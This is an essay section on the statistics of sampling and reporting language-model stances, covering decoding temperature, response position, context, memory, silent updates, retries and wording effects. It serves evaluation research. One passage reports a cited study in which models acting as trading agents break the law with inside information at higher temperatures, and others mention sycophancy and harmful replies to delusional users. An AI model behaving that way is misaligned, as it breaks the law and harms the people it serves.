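Choosing the clearest response can overstate how often a model takes a side, because a one-sided response is often easier to summarise than one that weighs both sides. Suppose a model is neutral 50 percent of the time, for a policy 30 percent of the time and against it 20 percent. If a researcher samples three responses and finds every one-sided response clearer than every neutral one, they will select a neutral response only when all three are neutral, which happens one time in eight. Seven eighths of the selected responses will therefore take a side, compared with half of all the model's responses.

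These examples assume that stance and style are linked, which may not be true for a given model and prompt. The researcher can check by coding the stance of every response and comparing the length or clarity of the responses that take each stance. Without that check, the bias of a rule such as "the clearest" is unknown, whereas the bias of the majority rule can be calculated with a formula.

### Temperature zero as a selection rule

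At temperature zero, the decoder picks the most likely token at each step, regardless of how common each stance is among the possible responses. It can therefore return a stance that most sampled responses contradict.

Here is an invented example with three possible first words:

| First word | Chance of this word | Then in favour | Then against |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| "No" | 35% | 0% | 100% |
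| "Although" | 25% | 20% | 80% |

At temperature 1, the chance of a response in favour is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 43 percent, and the other 57 percent of responses are against. At temperature zero, the decoder picks "Yes", the most likely first word, and then the most likely continuation, which is in favour. It does this every time, unless small numerical differences tip a near-tie. Responses against are more common overall, but they mostly start with one of two other openings, each less likely than "Yes".

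Finding the most probable complete response would not solve this. If each branch of the table stood for a single response, the most probable would still be "Yes" followed by an argument in favour, at 38 percent. Greedy decoding may not even find the most probable text. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example in which taking the second most likely token at one step leads to more likely tokens later, and so to a more probable sequence overall. The most probable text may also be untypical in other ways. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is often short, repetitive or bland.

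Sampling temperature can greatly change the result for some models. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put seven models in a scripted scenario where a trading agent can break the law by using inside information. They ran it 300 times at each of eleven temperatures. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3 percent of runs at temperature zero and 53.3 percent at 0.6, so a researcher who used only temperature zero would have recorded the model as law-abiding. Repeated batches at the same temperature differed by 3 to 10 percentage points. That variation is far too small to explain the increase, though the true rate at 0.6 may not be above half. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7 percent to about 30 percent, while Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never broke the law at any temperature.

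Joshi and colleagues describe the same pattern in tests where models labelled the sentiment or sarcasm of short texts. They report many cases in which a model gave the wrong label at temperature zero even though a clear majority of its sampled responses had the right one. The size of the effect is uncertain because they label one of their main plots a placeholder.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compared temperature zero with vendor-recommended settings and found no significant difference in the value scores of any of 11 models. Those scores combine many items, so answers to individual questions could still have changed in opposite directions. Temperature also affects some models more than others. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, with one set of agent software, DeepSWE-preview solved 20.4 percent of problems at temperature zero and 31.4 percent at temperature 1. Devstral-2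 solved about 64 percent at both zero and 0.2, though that is a much smaller change in temperature.

Temperature zero is the right setting for studying a product that runs at temperature zero, but it biases claims about what ordinary users see. It replaces a stance rate of 43 percent with one close to 0 or 100 percent, and repeating the request will not reveal the problem. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) measures models' positions on Swiss policy questions and referendums at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and acknowledges that these settings "may not reflect how users interact with models". *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on moral dilemmas, samples at a temperature above zero because the second most likely token could lead to a completely different answer.

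### Choosing the position after reading

Suppose a researcher reads three responses, chooses the second because it is the most interesting, and writes, "We analysed the second of three responses." The sentence is true, but it doesn't describe the selection rule. To identify the rule, a reader has to ask which response the researcher would have chosen if the same three had arrived in a different order. This researcher would have chosen the most interesting one wherever it appeared, so the rule was "the most interesting", which is content-dependent.

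Choosing a position after reading the responses can bias the result as much as any other content-dependent rule. If the researcher selects a response in favour whenever at least one of the three is in favour, the selected response will be in favour 66 percent of the time at *p* = 0.3. A reader who sees "the second of three" and assumes the position was fixed in advance will expect 30 percent. Exchangeability doesn't remove this bias, because it guarantees that position carries no information only when the researcher chooses it without reading the responses. Once the researcher has read them, the choice can depend on what they say.

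A fixed-position rule has to be set in advance and can't depend on what the responses say. The rule "the second response, unless it is a refusal, in which case the third" meets only the first condition. Suppose the model is in favour 30 percent of the time and refuses 40 percent of the time. The selected response is then in favour with probability 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.30, or 42 percent. Such a rule may suit a study of what the model argues when it does answer, but the study can't present 42 percent as the share of users who would see a response in favour.

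A researcher with many prompts might read the responses, choose one position (first, second or third), and use the response in that position for every prompt. This limits the bias because there are only three sets of responses to choose from. With ten prompts, each with a stance rate of 0.3, a position chosen in advance has three responses in favour on average. Choosing the position with the most responses in favour raises the average to 4.2, and choosing separately for each prompt raises it to 6.6. With 100 prompts, the best position has about 34 in favour on average instead of 30, so the bias is proportionally smaller but still present.

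Even with 500 problems, scores varied between runs in the coding experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues. An agent built on Qwen3-32B solved between 21.4 and 26.4 percent of the problems in ten runs under identical settings, averaging 23.9 percent. A team that looked at all ten scores before choosing which to report could have published 26.4 percent and accurately described it as the result of a single run.

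## When the second response differs from the first and third

Suppose a model's first and third responses argue against assisted dying and its second argues in favour. If the responses are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, each was equally likely to be the one that differed. But if something changed between the requests, the second may differ because it came second. One set of three responses isn't enough to distinguish these cases. With many sets, a researcher can compare how often the response in each position differs from the other two.

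### Comparing the three positions

Funk, Hoch and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that allows this comparison, reported in *ChatGPT's Response Consistency*. They entered 450 practice questions for medical exams three times each into versions 3.5 and 4 of ChatGPT, both now old.

| | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the first round | 57.6% | 86.4% |
| Correct in the second round | 57.1% | 85.8% |
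| Correct in the third round | 58.4% | 84.9% |
| Questions right in all three rounds | 44.9% | 77.8% |
| Questions right in some rounds and wrong in others | 26.9% | 14.7% |
| Questions wrong in all three rounds | 28.2% | 7.6% |

The choice of round made almost no difference to the total score, but it affected the verdict on ChatGPT 3.5 for 121 of the 450 questions.

To compare the rounds, Funk and colleagues used a test called Cochran's Q. With three rounds it reduces to

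*Q* = 3*S* / *m*

where *m* is the number of questions with mixed results and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each round's total and the average total. ChatGPT 3.5 got 259, 257 and 263 questions right, so *S* is 18.7, *m* is 121 and *Q* is 0.46. If position made no difference, a value at least this large would turn up with probability exp(−*Q*/2), or 79 percent of the time. The test could still have missed a small effect. To reach the usual 5 percent threshold, the second round would have had to score about 19 questions (4 percentage points) above or below the other two.

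The three responses can be in favour equally often without being exchangeable. For example, a model might answer "for, against, for" half the time and "against, for, against" the other half. Each response is then in favour 50 percent of the time, but the second always differs from the other two. A researcher should therefore also count how often each response differs from the other two. If the responses are exchangeable, each should be the odd one out in about a third of the sets where the three don't all agree.

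### Three requests in one conversation

If a researcher sends all three requests in one conversation, the model generates the second response with the first already in its context. This can make the second response either less or more similar to the first.

Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, found that models tend to move away from answers they have already given in the same conversation. They asked eight models, most of them from 2024, the same multiple-choice questions 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a row in one conversation. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 in about 70 percent of separate conversations, but within one conversation it chose all ten digits about equally often. On questions about preferences, the share of its most common answer fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the average drop across the eight models was 27 percentage points.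 Some answers didn't change, such as when GPT-4o was asked whether to vote for Trump or Biden and consistently chose Biden in both settings.

These shares are averages over 30 turns, so they don't show how far the second response alone would shift. Given the direction of the shift, though, a researcher who repeats a question in one conversation may underestimate how common the modal stance is. Asking for "a different answer" probably makes this worse. *NoveltyBench* (2025) found that this request, made with the earlier answers still in view, produced more variety than independent requests did.

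Refusals seem to persist from one response to the next. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on conversations made up of related questions. The models refused about 90 percent of the time after a refusal, but only 30 to 33 percent of the time after an answer. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely similar patterns across the behaviours tested. Some of this gap would appear even if earlier responses had no influence on later ones, because neighbouring questions were similar and a reason to refuse one would tend to apply to the next. But if earlier responses do have some influence, one chance refusal at the start could turn all three responses into refusals and make the model look firmer than it is.

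The earlier text need not concern the same question. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about how they intended to behave, then tasks that tested that behaviour. When the questionnaire and task shared a conversation, stated intentions about sycophancy (going along with other people's views) correlated at 0.47 with later behaviour. The correlation did not hold when the task had its own conversation. A questionnaire may likewise influence the answer to a stance question that follows it.

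It is harder to say how often context changes a response. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that earlier responses contaminated later ones in about 14 percent of the conversation turns examined, most often because the model kept to earlier content or style after the user had asked for something else. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini the last message of 180 conversations, with and without the preceding turns. Based on a judge model's verdicts, an estimated 44.7 percent of the response pairs differed in a way that could change what the user does. Tannenbaum generated only one response per condition, so the experiment has no noise floor, which is how much two responses differ even under identical conditions. Many last messages also make little sense alone, unlike a question such as "Should the law allow assisted dying?"

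The remedy is to start a new conversation for every request, including repeats of the same question. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with 73 patients' questions in *Quality and Dependability of ChatGPT and DingXiangYuan Forums for Remote Orthopedic Consultations*, and said they wanted the responses to be independent. Funk and colleagues opened a new chat "for each question", so they may have entered the same question three times in one chat.

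Researchers also need to make sure their software doesn't return a stored copy of the first response. A stored copy makes three responses look unanimous when the model has produced only one, though it doesn't bias the stance in either direction. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models as survey respondents, used a fresh seed for each of 20 repeats to avoid stored copies.

### Account memory

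Some chat products store notes about the user and use them in later conversations. If the notes stay the same throughout a study, they affect all three responses equally. A response's position in the sequence matters only if the product updates the notes between requests, for example by recording after the first response that the user is interested in assisted dying.

If account memory affects a response, it probably shifts it towards the user's apparent views, since experiments by Törnberg and Schimmel and by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues showed that models' answers shift when the prompt describes the user. Those experiments didn't test account memory, however, and direct evidence on it is scarce. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They used temporary chats to keep one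 conversation from affecting the next, but they couldn't test memory itself.

Temporary chats, or an account with memory turned off, are the simplest precautions. Sending requests through the programming interface (API) also avoids account memory, but the researcher may then be studying a different system. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in the ChatGPT interface, although OpenAI presented that API version as matching the chat model.

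### Sessions weeks apart

In *ChatGPT for Tinnitus Information and Support*, Jedrzejczak, Skarzynski and colleagues (2024) put ten questions about tinnitus (ringing in the ears) to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023, November 2023 and March 2024. Six experts, who were also the authors, rated each response from 1 to 5. The average rating rose significantly between the first and second sessions (*p* = 0.0093) and then levelled off.

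An update to the model could explain the rise, but so could chance or the raters' expectations. Jedrzejczak and colleagues generated only one response per question in each session, and they acknowledge that the difference might reflect randomness. Having six expert raters doesn't rule that out, because they all rated the same ten texts, and a batch that was better by chance in November would have raised all their scores. The experts also rated each session's responses soon after it took place, so by November they knew they were looking at a later version and might have expected improvement. The exam study avoided this problem by marking answers against a key.

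New raters could score the saved responses in shuffled order, without dates. This would remove the effect of expectation, but not the effect of chance in a single batch. The researchers would have needed several responses per question in each session to address that.

Hosted models sometimes change a great deal. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of them in March and 22.1 percent in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27 percent of its opinions changed. When the researchers ran the same version twice, only 2.8 percent (March) and 7.0 percent (June) changed, so they could attribute most of the 27 percent to the update.

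A more recent case lacks such a repeat. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with those from August for the same model name and the same 14 opening prompts in SpiralBench, a benchmark one of them had created. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, but in October helpful behaviour was more common, by a similar order of magnitude. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both runs, so a difference in procedure is less likely to explain the change.

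A hosted model can change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of token probabilities on 189 hosted models from ten providers over more than four months, and concludes that undisclosed changes are "pervasive". A small change in token probabilities may not alter any stance, but a researcher can't know in advance whether it will.

Responses sampled under the same model name may come from different versions of the model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine providers and found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Five of the nine documented a way to request one fixed version, but none of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed which exact version the chatbot was using. Even a fixed version may come with new system instructions or content filters, so a model with an unchanged,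 dated name may not have the configuration it had a month earlier. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats this as a separate problem.

Updates don't shift stances in a consistent direction, so a researcher can't correct for them afterwards. If a researcher collects all the first responses in one week and all the second responses in the next, an update between the two looks like an effect of position. Sending the three requests for each prompt close together avoids this, as does shuffling the whole list of requests. The researcher should also request a fixed version where one exists and record the date, time and model name of every response. Choosing one of the three responses at random would also make position uninformative, but the stance rate would then average the model's stances before and after the update.

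When sessions have to be weeks apart, each needs its own measure of how much responses vary between samples. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a "null test", which compares two independent samples from the same model before interpreting a difference between versions. The reasoning setting also has to stay the same, because changing it could change the answers even if the model hasn't been updated. Kaplan shows that a small Qwen model trained on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful looked no worse than one trained on correct advice, as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning turned off, its answers became steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew.

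### Retries after a refusal or a format error

Many scripts resend a request if the response is a refusal or isn't in the required format. The "second response" may then be the second usable one, which could be the fourth the model produced.

Take again the invented model that is in favour 30 percent of the time and refuses 40 percent, and suppose that it is against in the remaining 30 percent. Replacing a refusal once raised the share in favour to 42 percent. More generally, if *f* is the share in favour, *r* the refusal rate and *n* the maximum number of attempts, keeping the first response that isn't a refusal gives "in favour" with probability

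*f*(1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*)

With five attempts, "for" and "against" each come out at 49 percent. The ratio between them stays the same, but a model that refuses 40 percent of the time appears to refuse only 1 percent.

Discarding responses that fail a format check can also skew the balance of stances. If responses in favour tend to be a plain "yes" while half of those against include caveats that break the format, an even split becomes two to one in favour. Neutral responses are especially likely to be discarded when the format allows only "for" or "against".

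Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) describe a retry procedure in *From Associations to Activations*, a study of word associations in eight open models. In one task, the model had to choose the two words most closely related to a given word from a list of up to 16. The first attempt used greedy decoding. If the output broke the rules, the researchers sent a repair prompt that restated the rules and described the previous answer as invalid. If that failed too, they tried up to five more times at temperature 0.5. They kept the last response that followed the rules, and dropped the trial if none did.

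The share of first attempts that followed the rules ranged from 62.3 percent for rnj-1-instruct to 96.9 percent for phi-4. After retries, both models reached about 99 percent. So about 37 percent of the responses kept for rnj-1-instruct came from a repair prompt or a later retry, compared with 2 percent for phi-4. Comparing the two models therefore partly means comparing responses to different prompts, some sampled at a different temperature. This may matter little when the task is to pick two words from a list, but in a stance study, telling a model that its refusal was invalid pressures it to take a side.

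Because Schiekiera and colleagues publish these rates, readers can judge how much the retries might matter. Researchers studying stance can go further by counting refusals and format failures as results, numbering every attempt, and reporting first attempts separately. Automatic retries are safest when limited to technical failures, such as a lost connection. Even then, the researcher should check the error message, because a content filter that blocks a response can look like a technical fault.

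### Drafts chosen before the user sees them

A chat product could generate several drafts and show only the one that scores highest on some measure of quality. The provider would then have selected a response based on its content before the researcher applied their own selection rule. The displayed stance would shift towards whatever the scoring favours, perhaps caution or a confident tone.

If the product chooses each displayed response from several hidden drafts, comparing the first, second and third responses would not reveal it, because the selection would affect all three. The responses could be exchangeable and still give a different stance rate from the model's unselected output. This is not a problem for a claim about what users of the product see, but a claim about the model itself requires an interface that returns each response without choosing among drafts. If the documentation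 is unclear about this, the researcher should ask the provider. If the product shows two drafts and asks the user to pick one, the researcher should save both and choose by a rule fixed beforehand, such as always taking the one on the left.

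## How much current models vary on the same prompt

A selection rule can change a finding only if the responses differ. Its effect on a whole study also depends on how many prompts the study uses.

### Two sources of error in an average

Suppose a researcher sends *N* prompts, collects *K* responses to each, scores every response 1 if it is in favour and 0 if not, and averages the scores. The average can be off for two reasons. Another set of prompts might have had higher or lower stance rates, and the model might have given other responses to the same prompts. If the researcher draws the prompts independently from a larger pool, and the responses to each prompt are independent given its stance rate, then

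variance of the average = *V* / *N* + *S* / (*NK*)

Here *V* is the variance of the stance rates from prompt to prompt, and *S* is the average sampling variance, meaning the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the prompts. The formula takes three steps:

1. For one prompt, the mean of *K* responses has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*K* around that prompt's stance rate. Averaged over prompts, this is *S*/*K*.
2. The stance rates themselves vary from prompt to prompt with variance *V*. By the law of total variance, the two parts add up to *V* + *S*/*K* for each prompt.
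3. Averaging over *N* independent prompts divides this sum by *N*.

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding responses per prompt shrinks only the second. *S* is also half the rate at which two responses to the same prompt disagree, so sampling two responses per prompt is enough to estimate it.

The table applies the formula to the invented wavering and firm models from earlier and to a mixed model. Each model is in favour half the time overall. The table gives the standard error of the average (the square root of its variance) for ten prompts, in percentage points.

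| | 1 response per prompt | 3 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering: evenly split on every prompt | 15.8 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| Mixed: *V* and *S* are equal | 15.8 | 12.9 | 11.7 |
| Firm: always for on half the pool, always against on the rest | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

The first column is the same for all three because *V* + *S* always equals *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average stance rate.

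An error of that size can easily look like a political leaning. If the wavering model gives one response to each of ten prompts, 176 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of answers contain seven or more in favour. The chance of seven or more in favour is therefore 17 percent, and the chance of seven or more on either side is 34 percent. Keeping the second of three responses to each prompt, or recording the majority of the three, leaves these figures unchanged because the result is still equally likely to fall on either side. Averaging all 30 responses helps, because the chance that at least 70 percent of them fall on the same side is about 4 percent.

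With the firm model, ten randomly drawn prompts also give a lopsided result 34 percent of the time, but rerunning those ten gives the same result. A lopsided result is correct for those prompts and misleads only if it is taken to describe the whole pool. Someone who cares only about those ten can ignore the first term.

### What test questions reveal about the two terms

Wang (2025) measured both parts in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using more than 100,000 pairs of models on benchmarks with right and wrong answers. Wang calls *V* the data variance and *S* the prediction variance, and divides each by *N*. The extra division by *K* comes from averaging *K* responses.

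Most of the results concern the difference between two models' scores. When both models answer the same questions, an easy question raises both scores, so much of the variation between questions cancels out, but sampling variation remains because each model's responses are drawn separately. Wang found that sampling was typically the larger source of error in these comparisons. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from sampling.

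Averaging several responses can make a comparison much more sensitive. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems. Wang calculates that if two models each solve about half of them, their scores must differ by at least 11 percentage points to be statistically significant when the analysis uses one response per problem and ignores that both models faced the same problems. Comparing the scores problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many responses lowers it to between 2 and 4.

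The same reasoning applies to comparing two models' stances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models have identical stance rates on each of 50 prompts, and that *S* is 0.125 for both. Any difference between their totals is then due to sampling. With one response per prompt, the difference has a standard error of 7 points, so a gap of 10 points would not be unusual. With ten responses per prompt, the standard error is about 2 points.

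Wang also compared two temperatures on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Sampling contributed more error than the choice of questions at temperature 0.8 and less at 0.2, but the total error was similar. The invented models in the table show how this can happen. Lowering the temperature makes a wavering model behave more like a firm one, which moves variance from *S* to *V*. Repeated runs then agree more closely, but the average is no more reliable as an estimate for the whole pool of questions.

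When a set of prompts has been run several times, estimating *S* from disagreement among the responses to each prompt uses more of the information than comparing the runs' totals. Five runs of 100 prompts give only five totals to compare, but 100 sets of five responses. In Wang's simulation of this case, the estimate from totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual prompts.

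The formula carries over to stance, but the relative sizes of the two terms may not. Wang notes that all the data come from tests of correctness. Training pushes a model towards the right answer on an exam question, so a better model should give it more consistently, but a contested question has no right answer. Training might make a model consistently neutral on abortion and leave it inconsistent on a tax proposal, and you couldn't predict either from its exam results. Even on an exam, the total score can stay stable while individual answers change, as in the three rounds of medical questions that Funk and colleagues put to ChatGPT.

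### Variation in judgements and opinions

The healthcare cases in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* are closer to a stance study. The models rated how far a patient whose habits had damaged their health was responsible for the consequences. Each of the 19 configurations answered ten times, at temperature 1, and the typical share of the most common answer depended on the question:

| Question about the patient | Scale | Median share of the most common answer |
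|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harmful behaviour? | 5 points | 84% |
| Responsible for being denied a transplant? | 5 points | 68% |
| At fault for not receiving the kidney? | 7 points | 73% |
| Responsible for the harmful behaviour? | 7 points | 63% |

The questions in the first and last rows are almost the same, although the accompanying stories differ. Part of the gap probably comes from the scale, because a model's answers can vary among more neighbouring options when there are seven.

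These shares treat "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers even though they are on the same side. A study that codes only "for" and "against" would find the answers more consistent. But the share of the most common answer in a set of ten tends to overstate how often the model gives that answer. A model that chose between two options at random with equal odds would give the more common one 62 percent of the time on average in sets of ten. The 63 percent in the last row is therefore about what an even split between two options would produce.

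Variation also depends on how much freedom the question gives the model. When asked which of two patients should receive a kidney, with a random draw as the third option, most configurations chose the random draw in nearly every response. Their answers varied more on how responsible the patient was than on how to allocate the kidney.

The same model can answer one question identically every time and vary widely on another. *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future* (Bush, Aksoy and colleagues, 2025) gave sustainability questionnaires to five models from early 2025, 100 times each. When asked how AI would affect clean energy, Llama 3.3 gave the top rating on a six-point scale every time. Its answers on whether the shift to AI or the shift to sustainability was more important had a standard deviation of 1.82. The five models' averages on that second question were between 3.37 and 3.91, so one response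 from each would reveal very little about how they ranked. These models are now old, but the contrast is a reason not to quote a single figure for how much a model varies.

Some tasks produce hardly any variation. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models scored tweets and passages from news articles three times with different random seeds. The standard deviation across the three runs averaged about 0.018 and was zero for at least three quarters of the items. In a study like this, choosing the second run instead of the first would change very little. But a model has much less room to vary when scoring a supplied text than when writing an essay on assisted dying, and identical scores can hide differences in reasoning.

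Creative tasks are at the other extreme. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and collected 100 responses to each from every model, 12,000 in all, at the providers' default settings. They then divided the variance in two scores, the average originality of the ideas in a response and the number of ideas, among its sources:

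| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Which prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Sampling: same model, same prompt | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The percentages depend on what else varied in the experiment. The 12 models ranged from the small Mistral Nemo to Gemini 3 Pro, and the large differences between them reduce the share due to sampling. A researcher who studies only one model can leave out the first row, which covers those differences. Sampling then accounts for about 18 percent of the remaining variance in originality and 69 percent in the number of ideas.

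The originality score is also steadier than a stance code would be, because it averages across all the ideas in a response (a mean of nearly 48), whereas a response coded "for" or "against" is a single observation. But the task calls for variety, which a question about assisted dying does not. The experiment shows that one response can be a poor guide to a model's output, depending on the feature measured, but it doesn't give a percentage that applies to political opinions.

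### The noise floor

When a researcher changes the conditions and the model's response changes, they have to judge that difference against the noise floor, which is how much two responses differ under identical conditions.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) measures how much verdicts on whole conversations vary between identical runs. In its benchmark, one model plays a user and talks to the model under test, and a third model judges the conversation. Rerunning 148 conversations with the same settings gave the same verdict in 79.1 percent of cases. In a separate test on 300 combinations of topic, model and role, swapping the model that played the user left the verdict unchanged about 73 percent of the time.

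The simulated user adds only about 6 points to the second figure, because about 21 of its roughly 27 percent of verdicts would change even if nothing were altered. This baseline variation has two sources. The conversation can differ between runs, and the judge can give different verdicts on the same borderline case. Running the judge several times on the same transcript reduces only the second.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit of ChatGPT before the November 2026 US midterm elections that included a measure of the noise floor. The centre recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same election questions through each user's account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two judge models, which were not told which answers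 were personalised, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

With only one answer per setting, any difference between the answers with memory on and off could have been mistaken for an effect of memory. A second answer with memory off showed how much two answers differ without it. The difference between answers with memory on and off was larger than the difference between the two memory-off answers by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale (*p* < 0.001).

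Memory could produce an excess over the floor simply by making answers more variable, so the centre tested direction separately. It found that memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average (*p* < 0.05). The slant came from what the answers emphasised. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

This is direct evidence that account memory can shift a stance, but the shift is small, and the centre describes the analysis as preliminary. Comparing two answers from one account would not reveal it. The answers that define the floor may still reflect some personal information, because a model may see a user's name, approximate location and usage data even with memory off. If these affect the answers, they affect both, so the comparison isolates the effect of memory rather than of personalisation as a whole.

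### Does wording matter more than resampling?

A precise stance rate for one version of a question may be of little use if a small change in wording can reverse the answer. The evidence supports this objection to repeated sampling for some changes in wording but not for others.

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, tested nearly equivalent wordings of the same question. They showed eight models 200 statements expressing stereotypes and asked for a yes or no in five ways, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?". At temperature zero, the answer changed at least once across the five wordings in 17.1 percent of the 1,600 model-statement pairs.

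That figure needs a noise floor, and five wordings give an answer more chances to change than three repeats would. Gan and colleagues therefore compared three wordings with three identical calls, using the same 320 combinations of model and statement:

| | Three or two different wordings | The same number of identical calls |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed at least once in three | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Two answers disagreed | 7.0% | 4.2% |

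The figures for wordings are averages over every possible set of three and every possible pair. Even at temperature zero, identical calls produce about three fifths as much disagreement as different wordings do. Comparing 17.1 percent with 6.3 percent would have greatly exaggerated the effect of wording.

The remaining effect, the difference between 10.5 and 6.3 percent, is uncertain. Its 95 percent interval is about 1 to 7.5 percentage points if each combination of model and statement counts as a separate observation. If the calculation allows for there being only eight models, the interval runs from −0.5 to 9 points and includes zero. The models also differed, and in at least one, identical calls changed the answer more often than rewording did. Haase and colleagues likewise found that minor changes to their creative prompt, such as rephrasing it or adding spelling errors, had little effect.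 They attribute a large share of originality to prompts, but that share came from changes of strategy, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet.

Wording has a much larger effect when it changes what the question assumes. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared two ways of writing prompts about six political topics. Templated prompts insert a fixed phrase for the topic into a standard request. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the synthetic prompts as whole messages, modelled on real ones from chat logs. People ranked the prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them, and they placed the synthetic ones almost level with real messages and the templated ones lower.

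The templated and synthetic sets both included prompts meant to be neutral. Chalkidis sent these to GPT 5.4 mini, and three judge models scored each response from −2 to 2, with zero as neutral. Across 18 combinations of topic and type of request, scores for the two sets differed by 0.42 points on average, and the templated prompts produced the stronger lean in 14. Grok 4.3 gave similar results. The largest gaps were on climate change and the war in Ukraine, which together accounted for 85 percent of the total difference. On climate change, negative scores favour urgent action, and responses to requests for information averaged −1.63 with templated prompts and −0.39 with synthetic ones.

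Chalkidis attributes the gap to phrases such as "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which GPT 5.4 mini seems to have treated as a statement that the problem is serious. The study did not test repeated identical prompts, but sampling probably doesn't explain the climate gap. Each average covers about 50 responses on a scale from −2 to 2. Given the values of the two averages, the standard error of their difference is at most about 0.32, and the gap of 1.24 is almost four times that. For several other topics, the two methods differed by only a few hundredths of a point, which could easily be noise.

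Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found large effects when they made the wording politically loaded. Averaged over ten models and two response formats, switching from one side's terms to the other's moved the stance by 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Switching the assumptions built into the question moved it by 1.14 points. Some of the second shift may come from models agreeing with the assumption they were given, since the two versions made different claims.

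Whether wording or sampling dominates depends on how far the stance rate moves between wordings and how close it is to an even split within each. Take two invented models, each asked about assisted dying in two ways:

| | Stance rate, first wording | Stance rate, second wording | Two responses to the same wording disagree | Responses to different wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 18% | 82% |
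| Model B | 55% | 45% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

Model A's stance depends almost entirely on the wording, so resampling one version would measure the stance precisely for that wording but miss how it changes with the other. Model B's responses to the two wordings disagree half the time, but almost all of that disagreement comes from sampling. A researcher who sent each wording once could get "for" and "against" from either model and couldn't tell whether the wording or sampling was mainly responsible.

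A claim about a model's stance on an issue in general is therefore usually better supported by responses to many wordings than by the same number of responses to one. Gan and colleagues tested this with a fixed budget of 200 responses per model, taking the average over 360 prompt templates as the target. Estimates from a single template missed the target by 10.63 percentage points on average, while estimates from random draws across all the templates and statements missed it by 1.86. The templates also differed in task, assigned role and tone, so rewording alone doesn't explain the improvement.

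Some apparent disagreement between wordings is a difference in the kind of answer rather than in stance. Osman and colleagues compared several ways of asking Gemma-3-12B-IT about politicians' posts in 2,000 cases. They checked the inconsistent cases for responses in which the model said there was too little context, avoided taking a position, or discussed a side issue instead of the post's main claim. They concluded that disagreement between methods does not necessarily mean the underlying stance is unstable. Coding all such responses as "for" or "against" would make the model look more changeable than it is.

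### When the choice and the explanation differ

A single response can also yield two different codes. In another part of *BiAxisBias*, the eight models had to give both a choice and a short explanation. Gan and colleagues recorded whether the choice was the stereotyped option, and three judge models coded whether the explanation endorsed the stereotype. The two codes differed in 34.2 percent of 7,959 responses. In 31.2 percent of all responses, the choice was stereotyped but the explanation did not endorse the stereotype, and in 3.0 percent the reverse was true.

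These models did not necessarily contradict themselves. Some tasks asked which of two sentences sounded more natural, or which of two people a story was about, and did not allow "unknown" as an answer. A model can pick the stereotyped option because it has to pick something, and then explain that the stereotype is unfounded. The format also affected the models' choices, which matched their choices in the original format in only 61.2 percent of the cases compared.

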